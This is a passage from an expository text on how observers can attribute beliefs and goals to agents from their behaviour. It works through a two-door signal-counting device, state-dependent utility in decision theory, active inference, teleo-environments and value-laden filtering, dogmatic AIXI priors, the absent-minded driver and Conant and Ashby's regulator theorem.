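Each signal moves the count towards the correct side by 2q − 1 on average. The count finishes k steps to the correct side with probability 1 − ε and k steps to the wrong side with probability ε, so its average total movement is k(1 − 2ε). Dividing this by 2q − 1 gives N.

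The best k makes the total expected cost, Dε + N, as small as possible. For q = 0.85 the costs are:

| Lead before opening | Chance of wrong door | Average signals | Cost if D = 10 | Cost if D = 40 | Cost if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 2.68 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 4.24 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

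A lead of one is best when D is 10, a lead of two when D is 40, and a lead of three when D is 100. A lead of two is best when D is between about 14 and 63. An observer who attributes q = 0.85 to the device must therefore say that a wrong door matters to it between 14 and 63 times as much as one more signal.

The range depends on the belief. It is about 17 to 36 for q = 0.70, and about 26 to 429 for q = 0.95. The second range is so wide because, at q = 0.95, a lead of two leaves less than 0.3% doubt, which is worth reducing further only when the stakes are very high.

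Applying the Bellman equation at each count gives the same answer. Take q = 0.85 and D = 40. At count 1, opening the left door immediately has an expected loss of 0.15 × 40 = 6. Listening adds a loss of 1. The next signal is "left" with probability 0.745, in which case the device opens the left door with an expected loss of 1.21. The signal is "right" with probability 0.255, in which case the device returns to count 0, from which the expected loss is 3.89. The total expected loss for listening is 1 + 0.745 × 1.21 + 0.255 × 3.89, or about 2.9, so the device should listen.

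At count 2, opening the door costs 1.21 on average, while listening once more would cost about 1.7 at best, so the device should open the door. The 1.7 figure depends on the belief after a lead of three, which the device cannot hold because it has no internal state for it. The definition thus compares the device with policies that a machine with so few states could not carry out.

In the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, the payoffs of the two doors differ by 110 and q is 0.85. With these values, a device that stops after opening one door should wait for a lead of three. In the tiger problem, however, a new trial begins after each door, so time spent listening also delays later rewards, and a lead of two is best. An agent that waits for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step, counting the step on which it opens the door, compared with 0.98 for a lead of three. The same counting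 rule therefore supports different conclusions about what the agent wants, depending on whether the model attributed to it includes further trials.

### Starting from the goal

An observer can also begin with the goal and ask which beliefs fit. Suppose choosing a wrong door is 20 times as bad as taking one more signal. If the food stays put and the device starts from even odds, a lead of two is optimal for any q from about 0.66 to about 0.93. The device should stop sooner if signals are less reliable, because each adds too little information to be worth taking, or if they are more reliable, because one is enough.

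If D is 100, the beliefs that fit lie between 0.53 and 0.55 or between 0.89 and 0.99. With so much at stake, a device that expects 70% of signals to be right should wait for a larger lead, but one that expects 54% to be right should act on a lead of two, because it would have to listen for a very long time to become much surer. If D is below about 13.7, no value of q makes a lead of two optimal. So, assuming the simple model of the doors and signals, even an observer with no view about the signals can conclude that, if the device wants the food, a wrong door is at least that much worse than one more signal.

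Under the map with q = 0.15, the device believes the signals are usually wrong. Opening the left door at count 2 is then optimal if the device prefers the empty door to the one with food by between 14 and 63 times the cost of a signal. An observer who sees only the device's policy therefore cannot tell whether the device trusts the signals and wants the food, or distrusts the signals and wants to avoid the food.

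### Probabilities that rescaled payoffs can offset

Decision theorists have long known a more general trade-off. Let b be an agent's belief and U(z, a) the utility of action a in state z. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, Σ_z b(z) U(z, a). In this sum, the probability and the utility for each state occur only as a product. An observer can therefore replace b with almost any other belief b̂ and make up for the change in the utilities, as Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows in one line:

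Σ_z b(z) U(z, a) = Σ_z b̂(z) · [b(z)/b̂(z)] U(z, a).

The only restriction is that both beliefs must give every state nonzero probability. The new utility of each state is the old one multiplied by b(z)/b̂(z).

Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.2. Carrying the umbrella has a payoff of −1 whatever the weather, and being caught in the rain without it has a payoff of −10. A second observer says this person thinks rain has probability 0.8. The observer multiplies the payoffs in rain by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and the payoffs in dry weather by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

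| Description | Action | Payoff in rain | Payoff if dry | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain has probability 0.2 | carry | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rain has probability 0.2 | leave | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| Rain has probability 0.8 | carry | −0.25 | −4 | −1 |
| Rain has probability 0.8 | leave | −2.5 | 0 | −2 |

In the first description, the person thinks it will probably stay dry but hates getting wet. In the second, they expect rain and do not mind it much, but they strongly dislike carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Each action has the same expected payoff under both descriptions, so the person would make the same choices under either, including between umbrellas of different weights.

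Giving the person new information does not distinguish the two descriptions if they agree about how likely the evidence is in each state. Suppose the sky is dark in the morning on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry days. After a dark sky, the probability of rain is 0.43 under the first description and 0.92 under the second. The expected payoffs of carrying and leaving the umbrella are −1 and −4.29 under the first, and −0.54 and −2.31 under the second. Each expected payoff under the second description is 0.54 times the one under the first, so carrying is better under both. After a clear sky, the probabilities of rain are 0.03 and 0.36, and leaving the umbrella is better under both.

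This holds in general because both descriptions use the same likelihoods in Bayes' rule, so the ratios b(z)/b̂(z) still cancel. The overall probability of the evidence differs between the descriptions, but dividing every action's expected payoff by it does not change how the actions rank.

The two-door device can therefore start with a belief that favours one side. Let q be 0.70 and D be 25, which makes a lead of two optimal from even odds. If the observer instead assumes that the device starts out 70% sure the food is on the left, the payoffs must be multiplied by 0.5/0.7 when the food is on the left and by 0.5/0.3 when it is on the right. The penalty for opening the wrong door is then about 18 if the food is on the left and 42 if it is on the right, and the penalty for each signal is 0.71 and 1.67 respectively. Because the stakes are higher when the food is on the right, the device opens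 the right door at count −2, when it is only 70% sure the food is there, but opens the left door only when it is 93% sure.

In a POMDP whose hidden state changes over time, the factor has to stay with the state in which the run began, and the observer must include that starting state in the description of Z. The argument then applies to every policy. It does not let the observer change q, because q determines how likely each signal is in each state. Two descriptions with different values of q would assign different likelihoods to the same signals, and a single factor for each state could not compensate for the difference. The stakes that fit the device therefore depend on q.

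### Savage's theorem and state-dependent utility

Decision theorists in the twentieth century hoped to measure beliefs through choices alone. Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey proposed inferring a person's probabilities from the bets they would accept. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem seemed to complete that project. Savage stated postulates about a person's preferences among *acts*, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy these postulates, they determine a unique probability for every event. They also determine the utility of every consequence, up to the choice of zero and unit.

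The trade-off seems to make that impossible, since the same preferences also fit a second belief. Savage gets a unique belief because he represents preferences with a utility that depends only on the consequence, not on the state in which the person receives it. In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella must then be equally bad in rain and in dry weather. This rules out the second description, in which the disutility of carrying it is 0.25 in rain and 4 in dry weather.

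One of Savage's postulates does refer to states. As *Context-dependent Utilities* summarises it, a person's preference between two constant acts, given some event, must not depend on the event. A constant act has the same consequence in every state, such as receiving ten dollars. The postulate constrains only the order of preferences. If someone prefers ten dollars to five when it rains, they must also prefer ten to five when it is dry, but the difference may matter four times as much to them in one case as in the other. Multiplying utilities by a positive number does not change this order. More simply, both descriptions represent the same preferences, so those preferences satisfy Savage's postulates under both descriptions or neither.

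The economist Karni (2008) bases an objection on this in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*. He argues that treating constant acts as having constant utility is a convention that no choice could refute. Even if a person really has probabilistic beliefs and follows all of Savage's postulates, choices can't test whether the probabilities in the theorem are that person's beliefs.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same objection in 1990 with an example about currencies, which Baccelli retells. Suppose a dollar will be worth one franc if some event happens and half a franc if it doesn't. A person is indifferent between winning ten dollars if the event happens and winning ten dollars if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that dollars have constant utility will conclude that the person gives the event a probability of one half. In francs, the same choice is between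 winning ten if the event happens and five if it doesn't, so an observer who assumes that francs have constant utility will conclude that the person gives it a probability of one third. Both observers follow Savage's method, and they can't tell from the person's choices which currency to treat as constant.

Ramsey tried to start from an event that a person does not care about in itself. Baccelli replies that this assumes the problem away, because the choices meant to identify such an event also fit other probabilities if the person values prizes differently depending on whether the event happens.

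The convention is harmless for many purposes, such as predicting which bets someone will take, where either description works. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to know what the agent believes. It also applies to Biehl and Virgo's definition, because the reward R(z, a) in a POMDP may depend on the hidden state in any way. Their definition does not adopt Savage's convention, so his theorem cannot single out one of the beliefs the definition permits.

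### When an agent can influence the outcome

Nobody can change the weather by carrying an umbrella. When an agent's choices do affect which state occurs, the trade-off can break down. Economists call such cases *moral hazard*. Suppose a driver has an accident with probability 0.1 when careful and 0.3 when careless. Let an alternative description multiply the utilities by w₁ if there is an accident and by w₂ if there is none. To keep the products unchanged, it has to divide the probabilities by the same numbers, and they must still sum to 1 for both ways of driving:

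0.1/w₁ + 0.9/w₂ = 1 and 0.3/w₁ + 0.7/w₂ = 1.

The only solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1, so no alternative exists. Baccelli proves the general result that an agent's choices fix its beliefs if it can bring about as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. Distributions are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. The main idea of the result goes back to Jacques Drèze in 1961.

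The proof relies on some strong assumptions. The agent must find every way of exerting influence equally burdensome, which is doubtful for a driver who finds care tiring. The utility of a consequence also must not depend on the act that led to it, because otherwise the observer could choose separate factors for careful and careless driving, and the problem would return. Baccelli considers this assumption comparable in kind to Savage's, though weaker. The observer also has to know the agent's preferences over a large range of bets, but the policy for one task reveals far fewer preferences. And no agent can influence the state in which it starts, so the argument does not apply to factors that depend only on the starting state.

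Baccelli also argues that the problem can be solved without influence. Some people judge each option by the least favourable of several probability distributions. The distribution that matters then varies from option to option, as it does for the driver, and the same proof can identify the whole set. But a large set may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a lack of knowledge, so the set may not measure beliefs alone. The problem is thus hardest for an agent that maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution, which is the agent the formal work on attribution assumes.

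Karni's theory replaces states with *effects*, such as a heart attack, which a person can make more or less likely by actions such as dieting. A *constant utility bet* pays amounts that exactly offset how good or bad each effect is in itself. Someone who holds such a bet does not care which effect occurs, so news about the effects should not change how they rank the available actions. This pattern can be observed in choices, which gives the idea of constant utility some behavioural content. Under Karni's axioms, the idea leads to unique probabilities.

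A theory that gives an agent unique probabilities may still give the wrong ones. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two systems of axioms for preferences that depend on the state. The first requires an arbitrary auxiliary probability and doesn't yield unique probabilities. The second does, but even when preferences don't depend on the state, its probabilities may disagree with those of an established theorem in which utility is constant across states.

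The choice of description can also have practical consequences. Karni cites work on insurance in which an insurer represents a client's present preferences correctly but with the wrong probabilities and utilities. When new information arrives, the insurer may then predict the client's new preferences wrongly. It might offer a policy that the client accepts but that no longer gives the client a reason to take the precautions the insurer expects. This is consistent with the umbrella result, because in that example the two descriptions agreed about the evidence and the person could not influence the weather.

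### Goals written as probabilities

So far, beliefs have been probabilities and goals have been numbers of another kind. *Active inference*, which extends the free energy principle from perception to action, writes goals as probabilities as well. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets it beside the standard theory. In his account, a *goal distribution* g gives each possible observation a probability, which is high for observations the agent would like to receive. The *surprise* of an observation s, measured against the goal, is −log g(s). A policy π is better the lower its *expected free energy*:

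G(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(sₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; sₜ).

The first sum is the expected surprise over all time steps. The second is the information the agent expects its observations to give about the hidden state. Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37 degrees. The creature finds cold surprising in this sense, so it puts on a coat. Levine describes a goal as "a prediction the agent works to make true".

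Minimising the first sum alone is the same as maximising expected utility, with log g(s) as the utility of each observation. Utilities can also be converted into goal probabilities. In the first umbrella description, the payoffs are 0 for being dry without an umbrella, −1 for carrying one and −10 for being caught in the rain. Raising e to the power of each payoff and dividing each result by their total gives goal probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. Levine notes that this conversion loses nothing, because every bounded utility on observations is the logarithm of some goal distribution, apart from an added constant.

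Beliefs and goals now have the same mathematical form, but they have different roles. The person with the umbrella believes that they will get soaked with probability 0.2 if they leave it at home. The goal distribution gives getting soaked a probability of about 1 in 30,000. Evidence such as a dark sky changes the first number but not the second, and the person takes the umbrella because of the gap between them. In the formula, the belief determines how likely each observation is under a policy, and the goal distribution determines how much that observation counts against the policy.

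If an agent used its predictions as its goal distribution, it would do best by finding the most predictable place and staying there. Critics of the theory have raised this as the *dark room* problem, since a dark and quiet room offers few surprises. Levine gives the two standard answers, that the goal distribution is separate from the prediction and that the second sum rewards the agent for learning.

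The second sum makes active inference differ from the POMDP account. In a POMDP, the two-door device listens only because a better-informed choice of door has a higher expected reward. An active-inference agent also values the information directly. With q = 0.85, a signal provides 0.27 units of information at count 0 (using natural logarithms), 0.15 at count 1 and 0.03 at count 2. An observer could also describe the device as listening because it values information, and as opening a door once there is little left to learn.

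Information also gives utilities a fixed scale. In the standard theory, doubling every utility changes no decision, but in active inference, doubling log g doubles the goal's weight relative to the information. An observer therefore has to choose the scale when turning a utility into a goal distribution.

Probability and utility still trade off in the first sum as long as the agent observes the relevant state, as the person with the umbrella observes the rain. They do not trade off in the second sum, which depends on the belief but not on the goal. The expected information from the first signal is 0.27 units for a device that starts from even odds and 0.23 for one that starts 70% sure of the left door. Rescaling the payoffs for each door does not change either number, so the two descriptions can imply different choices about whether to listen.

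## What behaviour alone allows an observer to attribute

A belief map links beliefs to internal states, so an observer needs to know how those states change to use one. Often only the agent's behaviour is available. McGregor and colleagues consider an observer who knows the agent's whole policy but nothing about its internals, and ask which beliefs and goals would make that policy the best possible.

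*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) treats a policy as something that changes as the agent uses it. At the start, the two-door device's policy is to open a door once one side leads by two. After one "left" signal, it has a different policy, which opens the left door if the next signal is also "left". The paper calls this kind of policy a *transducer*. A transducer gives a probability for each output. For each output and input that may follow, it also gives another transducer, which describes the rest of the run. The device that counts and the device that stores every signal have different internal states, but they are the same transducer.

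### Teleo-environments

A *teleo-environment* (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) is a transducer on the other side of the exchange. Its inputs are the agent's actions, and its outputs are sensor values together with the hidden marks of a success event. Both sides produce their outputs at the same moment, so an action can affect only what comes on later steps. For a policy π and a teleo-environment τ, the probability of at least one success, which the agent tries to make as high as possible, satisfies

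S(π, τ) = P(success now) + Σ P(a, s, no success now) · S(π′, τ′).

The sum is over actions a and sensor values s, and π′ and τ′ are the policy and teleo-environment that remain after action a, sensor value s and no success. Successes after the first add nothing.

If no other policy has a higher S, then τ is a *permissible attribution*. τ does not have to resemble the true environment, which plays no part in the framework. Attributing τ to the agent also does not imply that the agent reasons about τ. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues point out that their framework cannot distinguish these two beliefs, because both describe the same state of the jar.

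### Why belief and goal form one object

The process that the agent's beliefs are about also produces the success mark. To say when success occurs, an observer has to specify facts such as which door hides the food, so changing the attributed environment also changes the goal. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, by contrast, a researcher infers an agent's reward from its behaviour and usually takes the environment as known.

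Suppose an agent has to pick one of two doors without hearing any signals. One observer says the agent believes that the food is on the left with probability 0.6, and that food on either side is edible half the time. Another says the agent believes that the food is on the left with probability 0.3, that food on the left is always edible, and that food on the right is edible two times in seven. Both descriptions give a 0.30 chance of edible food behind the left door and 0.20 behind the right. They are the same teleo-environment, because a teleo-environment records only how probable the sensor values and successes are after each sequence of actions. Savage's method leaves them as two candidate beliefs, because a change in utility can offset a change in probability.

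Even when an agent receives signals, teleo-environments that have little in common can make the same policy optimal. The classic theorems of decision theory let an observer derive from preferences a representation that is unique up to fairly simple transformations, but an observer who starts from behaviour has no such guarantee.

### An attribution in which the device wants food

Success for the two-door device might mean opening the door with the food on its only try. If listening carries no penalty, no policy is optimal for this goal, because the device can always improve its chances by waiting for a larger lead. The probability of success approaches 1 without reaching it, but a device that listens forever never succeeds.

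A success event can't include a small penalty per signal, as a reward can, but a risk per signal can have the same effect. Suppose that with each signal there is a 5% chance that someone removes the food without the device noticing. If each signal is right with probability 0.85, the device finds the food with probability 0.81 if it waits for a lead of one, 0.85 for a lead of two, and 0.80 for a lead of three. A lead of two is best whenever the risk per signal is between about 1.6% and 7.8%, so the observer can attribute a desire for food to a device that waits for a lead of two by also attributing a belief in a risk of that size.

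### Every policy is optimal for something

Every policy has at least one permissible attribution of beliefs and goals. McGregor and colleagues define a "doom environment", in which success never occurs. Every policy is optimal there, because none has any chance of success. An observer can therefore describe a machine that acts on coin flips as believing that it will fail whatever it does. This description doesn't explain the machine's behaviour, because it would fit any other behaviour equally well.

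A stricter requirement is that the policy be the only optimal one, so that the attribution determines exactly what the agent does. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

A random policy cannot meet this requirement. Suppose that after some history a policy listens with probability 0.6 and opens the left door with probability 0.4. It is then a mixture of two other policies, one that always listens at that point and one that always opens the left door. Its chance of success is 0.6 times the first policy's chance plus 0.4 times the second's. This average cannot be higher than both chances, so at least one of the two policies does at least as well as the mixture.

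McGregor and colleagues also prove that, for any policy and teleo-environment, some deterministic policy does at least as well. Their summary, that every environment has an optimal deterministic policy, is slightly too strong, because in the case of free listening every policy can be improved on and so none is optimal.

### The trivial attribution

For the other half of the theorem, they construct a suitable teleo-environment for any deterministic policy. For the two-door device, it works as follows, with doing nothing after it stops counted as an action:

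- Each signal is "left" or "right" with equal probability, whatever has happened before.
- As long as every earlier action was the one that the device's own rule prescribes, each step brings success with probability 3/4.
- Once the device has departed from its rule, success never occurs again.

The device always follows its rule, so its chance of having had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, and it is certain to succeed eventually. A device that opens a door after a single signal departs from the rule with its second action. By then it has had two chances of success and misses both with probability 1/16, so it succeeds with probability 15/16. A device that departs only after one particular series of ten signals is much less likely to fail, but that series may occur before any success, so its chance of success is still below 1. Every policy except the first device's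 has a chance of success below 1 for the same reason.

Under this attribution, which does not involve food, the device believes that the signals carry no information and that if it departs from its rule even once, it can never succeed.

Any number strictly between 0 and 1 could replace 3/4. If success were certain by some step, the agent's later actions could not matter, and policies that differed only in those actions would tie. Policies would also tie if some sensor value could never occur, because the response to it would make no difference. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a teleo-environment has a unique optimal policy, success must remain uncertain and every sensor value must remain possible for as long as the agent follows that policy.

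The attribution in which the device wants food therefore does not determine its policy completely. After opening a door, the device has used its only try, so it would do equally well if it kept listening instead of stopping. The trivial attribution does predict that it stops. Whether an attribution determines a unique policy is thus a poor guide to how sensible the attribution is.

### A belief that experience never corrects

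The trivial attribution has a precedent in work on *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Unlike the agent in a teleo-environment, it observes its rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly AIXI can behave with an unsuitable prior.

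A *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. It combines an ordinary prior with an added environment that gives exactly the observations and rewards the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives reward 0 forever if the agent ever departs from it. While the agent follows the policy, the ordinary prior and the added environment make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weight. If the added environment starts with 100 times the weight of the ordinary prior, the agent stays 99% sure that departing would mean reward 0 forever. It therefore values any departure at less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps to the policy unless the policy's own expected value falls to about that level.

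An agent with a trivial belief can thus learn from experience indefinitely without losing the belief, because only a departure would test it. Its other beliefs can be realistic. For example, an observer could attribute to the two-door device a correct model of the food and the signals, and add only the clause about departures. Requiring the attributed beliefs to fit everything the agent has experienced would not rule out this attribution.

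Leike and Hutter prove a related result about *Pareto optimality*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two policies that behave differently, there is an environment that leads to a point where their actions differ, then gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after any other. This environment is a POMDP with finitely many states, so the result does not depend on exotic environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of prior. An observer could therefore attribute almost any computable behaviour to an ideally rational learner with a suitably odd prior.

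### Detecting agents by their behaviour

If an agent is anything that behaves optimally for some teleo-environment, then everything is an agent. If the behaviour must also be uniquely optimal, then every deterministic system is an agent, including a heater that is stuck on, and every system that randomises is excluded. People who ask whether something is an agent are not asking whether it is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues call their uniqueness result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope that an observer could identify agents by some distinctive behaviour.

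In 2018, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg described a Bayesian method for deciding whether a system's behaviour better fits an agent or a mere device. McGregor and colleagues point out that the method assumes the researcher already has well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. A researcher can still compare two such classes without contradicting the theorem, but a class of agents that includes every teleo-environment will cover all deterministic behaviour.

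McGregor and colleagues doubt that the trivial attribution would ever be useful for explaining a real agent, but they accept that their framework gives no way to rank permissible attributions. Ruling out the trivial one requires a further criterion from outside the definition of optimality.

### Updating on not having succeeded

As the agent acts and receives sensor values, its remaining policy changes, and the observer needs an attribution for what remains. The obvious choice is to update the old attribution by Bayes' rule on the action and the sensor value. McGregor and colleagues found that this can go wrong. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then what remains of the policy is always optimal for the teleo-environment updated on the action, the sensor value and *the absence of success*. They call this *value-laden filtering*. (Filtering is the engineering term for updating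 a belief step by step about something that changes.) If the teleo-environment has hidden states z, the updated belief is

b′(z′) ∝ Σ_z f(z′, s, no success | z, a) b(z),

where ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The agent never receives the success mark and may in fact have succeeded, yet the attributed belief treats failure so far as a known fact.

McGregor and colleagues explain the reason with a two-step example. On the first step, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X, or fails with probability 0.1 and enters environment Y. Its sensors cannot distinguish X from Y. To succeed on the second step, it must take action A in X or action B in Y.

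| Second action | If the agent is in X (0.9) | If the agent is in Y (0.1) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | has already succeeded, succeeds again | never succeeds | 0.9 |
| B | has already succeeded | succeeds now | 1.0 |

The agent should take action B, although it is probably in X. If it is in X, it has already achieved its goal and its action makes no difference. Similarly, someone who has sent an application that probably arrived may send a second copy, because the copy matters only if the first was lost.

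An observer who updates on the sensor value alone will say that the agent is 90% sure it is in X. With that belief and a fresh goal of succeeding at least once from now on, the agent should take action A, so the observer's description no longer fits its behaviour. Value-laden filtering excludes X, because the agent could have entered X only by succeeding. An observer who uses it will say that the agent is certain it is in Y, and with that belief action B is optimal.

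The proof uses the formula for S. A success now contributes the same amount whatever the agent does later, so the agent's later actions affect only the terms for histories without success. If some continuation were better than the agent's own after one of these histories, the agent could have raised its overall chance of success by following its old policy up to that point and then switching. The old policy therefore could not have been optimal.

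Ordinary updating can fail for very simple agents too. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent always outputs 0. Until the first success, each step brings success with probability 3/4, provided that the agent has always output 0. After the first success, further successes depend in the same way on always outputting 1. Only the first success counts, so always outputting 0 is the unique best policy. After one step, an observer who updates only on what the agent sensed assigns probability 3/4 to a success having occurred. If the observer treats the rest of the run as a new problem with this belief, always outputting 0 has a 13/16 chance of success and always outputting 1 has a 15/16 chance, so the agent's unchanged policy is no longer the best one under the updated description.

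The beliefs that value-laden filtering produces can look odd. One example is the version of the two-door device where the device wants food and someone may remove the food. While the device listens, no success is possible, so value-laden and ordinary updating agree. At count 2 the device opens the left door, 97% sure that this is the better side. After the next step, value-laden filtering makes the device certain that the food was on the right or had gone. Few people would say the device believes this. But the theorem shows only that the updated attribution is permissible, and in general many others are too.

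### Counting only the first success

An observer can restore ordinary updating by changing the goal. McGregor and colleagues define a *truncated* version of any teleo-environment, with the same sensor values but no marks of success after the first. Truncation does not change any policy's probability of at least one success, so the same policies are optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's beliefs in a truncated teleo-environment can always update on actions and sensor values alone.

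In the example with X and Y, the observer may now say that the agent is 90% sure it is in X. Under the truncated goal, neither action can succeed in X, so action A has no chance of a first success on this step and action B has a chance of 0.1. In general, ordinary updating multiplies every continuation's chance of success by the same number, the probability that the agent has not yet succeeded. This does not change how the continuations rank, so the agent's policy stays optimal.

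The two descriptions predict the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show which to prefer. In the first, the agent is certain it has failed and wants a future success, while in the second it thinks it has probably succeeded and cares only about the case in which it has not. The second is closer to how a person would describe the situation and agrees with what a well-informed onlooker would expect, but it gives the agent a goal that depends on the past.

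### Agents that are optimal only within limits

Real agents have limited memory and abilities. An agent may fall short of the best possible policy and still do as well as anything within its limits could. McGregor and colleagues represent such limits by a set of policies, and call an agent optimal within the set if no other member does better. (A different approach, which they do not take, is to subtract a cost for the resources that the agent uses.)

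Value-laden filtering still works if the set of policies is *closed under trajectory splicing*. Splicing two policies means following the first until a particular history has occurred, then doing what the second would do after that history. If the resulting policy always belongs to the set, the earlier proof still holds, because the agent could have switched to any better continuation. Updated agents are compared only with members of the set that could have produced the same history.

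The set of all deterministic policies is closed under splicing. The set of policies available to an agent with an unsteady hand, which takes every action with a probability of at least 1%, is also closed. If there is more than one action, the set of policies for machines with a fixed number of internal states is not closed under splicing, because the machine may need extra memory to recognise the history at which it should switch policies.

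The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that can toss a coin only once in its lifetime does not meet it, because a spliced policy might need a second toss. McGregor and colleagues assert, without a formal proof, that value-laden filtering still works for this agent. Some deterministic continuation is always at least as good as a random one, and the agent can switch to it without a second toss.

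### The absent-minded driver

Both the uniqueness result and the update result can fail when an agent's memory is limited. In McGregor and colleagues' version of a well-known problem, a motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and a driver succeeds only by leaving at the second. The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember having passed any, and so can choose only a probability p of leaving, which is the same at every exit. The driver continues once and then leaves with probability (1 − p)p, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Drivers who always leave or always continue never succeed.

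The best memoryless policy is therefore random, and no other memoryless policy does as well. The argument that a random policy always ties with one of its components fails here, because the components are not available to this driver. A driver who tossed one coin before setting out, to choose between always leaving and always continuing, would never take the second exit. The driver has to toss the coin at each exit, and a policy that does this is not a mixture of other memoryless policies.

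At the start, the observer can attribute to the driver the goal of leaving at the second exit, because the driver does as well as a memoryless driver can. Once the driver has continued past the first exit, success in the updated teleo-environment requires leaving at the next one. The driver still leaves with probability 1/2, and so succeeds with probability 1/2. A memoryless driver who leaves with probability 0.9 could also have come this far, and would now succeed with probability 0.9. The driver is therefore no longer optimal, even among memoryless drivers, for the attribution that value-laden filtering produces.

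Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the problem with different payoffs. The driver gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for passing both. Always continuing yields 1. Tossing a coin at each exit yields 1.25 on average, and the best plan, leaving with probability 1/3 at each exit, yields an average of 4/3. They also show that randomising is strictly better than every deterministic plan only if the agent may face the same choice twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart. Forgetting an earlier signal, for example, does not give randomising this advantage.

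One of their main concerns was whether the best plan still looks best to the driver on reaching an exit. That depends on what the driver then believes. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so it seems reasonable for a driver at an exit to assign a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. But if the driver could now choose a new probability of leaving, for this exit and any later one, 2/3 would yield 1.8 on average and the original 1/3 only 1.6. The driver therefore wants to abandon the plan, despite having learned nothing unexpected and still wanting the same things.

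The conflict disappears if the driver chooses only for the present exit and assumes that any other choice will follow the plan. Leaving and continuing are then both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to deviate. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to Piccione and Rubinstein, also concludes that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that this is neither paradoxical nor inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning somewhat appealing but thought neither universally valid.

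An observer attributing a belief to the driver at an exit also has to decide how to calculate it. The figure of 3/5 comes from counting how often the driver is at each exit over many trips. Another method divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits where the driver has to choose on that trip, which gives the first exit a probability of 2/3. Both methods give the same answer as Bayes' rule for agents that never face the same choice twice without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which method is right for the driver, but they showed that an agent using the second can be led to accept bets that lose money on average.

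## Why success at a task always permits an attribution of beliefs

Every policy is optimal for some pair of beliefs and goals, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with the agent's surroundings. An observer who knows the true environment, and knows that the agent succeeds at a task there, can look for beliefs about that environment that fit the success. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, have long claimed that a successful agent must have a model of what it controls. The theorem they usually cite, from 1970, proves much less. A theorem from 2025 does prove a version of the claim, in which the model is part of an observer's description.

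### Conant and Ashby's theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that regulation requires making a model. In their setup, an event occurs in the system, the regulator responds, and the event and response together determine an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the regulator is the hunter's brain, the system includes the bird and the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

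They first describe success by a set of good outcomes, but for the theorem they call a regulator optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of the outcomes. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

Suppose a controller sets the heater in a greenhouse each evening. Half the nights are cold and half are mild, and the controller can tell which is which. The morning temperature depends on the night and the setting:

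| Night | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5° | 10° | 15° |
| Mild | 10° | 15° | 20° |

A controller that chooses "high" on cold nights and "low" on mild nights always produces 15 degrees, so the entropy is zero.

The main step in the proof shows that an optimal regulator never leaves the choice between two outcomes to chance. Suppose the controller chooses "high" on 80% of cold nights and "low" on the rest. The morning temperature is then 15 degrees with probability 0.9 and 10 degrees with probability 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so this controller can't be optimal. If an optimal regulator uses several responses to one event, they must all lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby then keep one of these responses for each event and drop the others. This leaves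 the outcomes unchanged and makes the response a function of the event, and this function is their "model".

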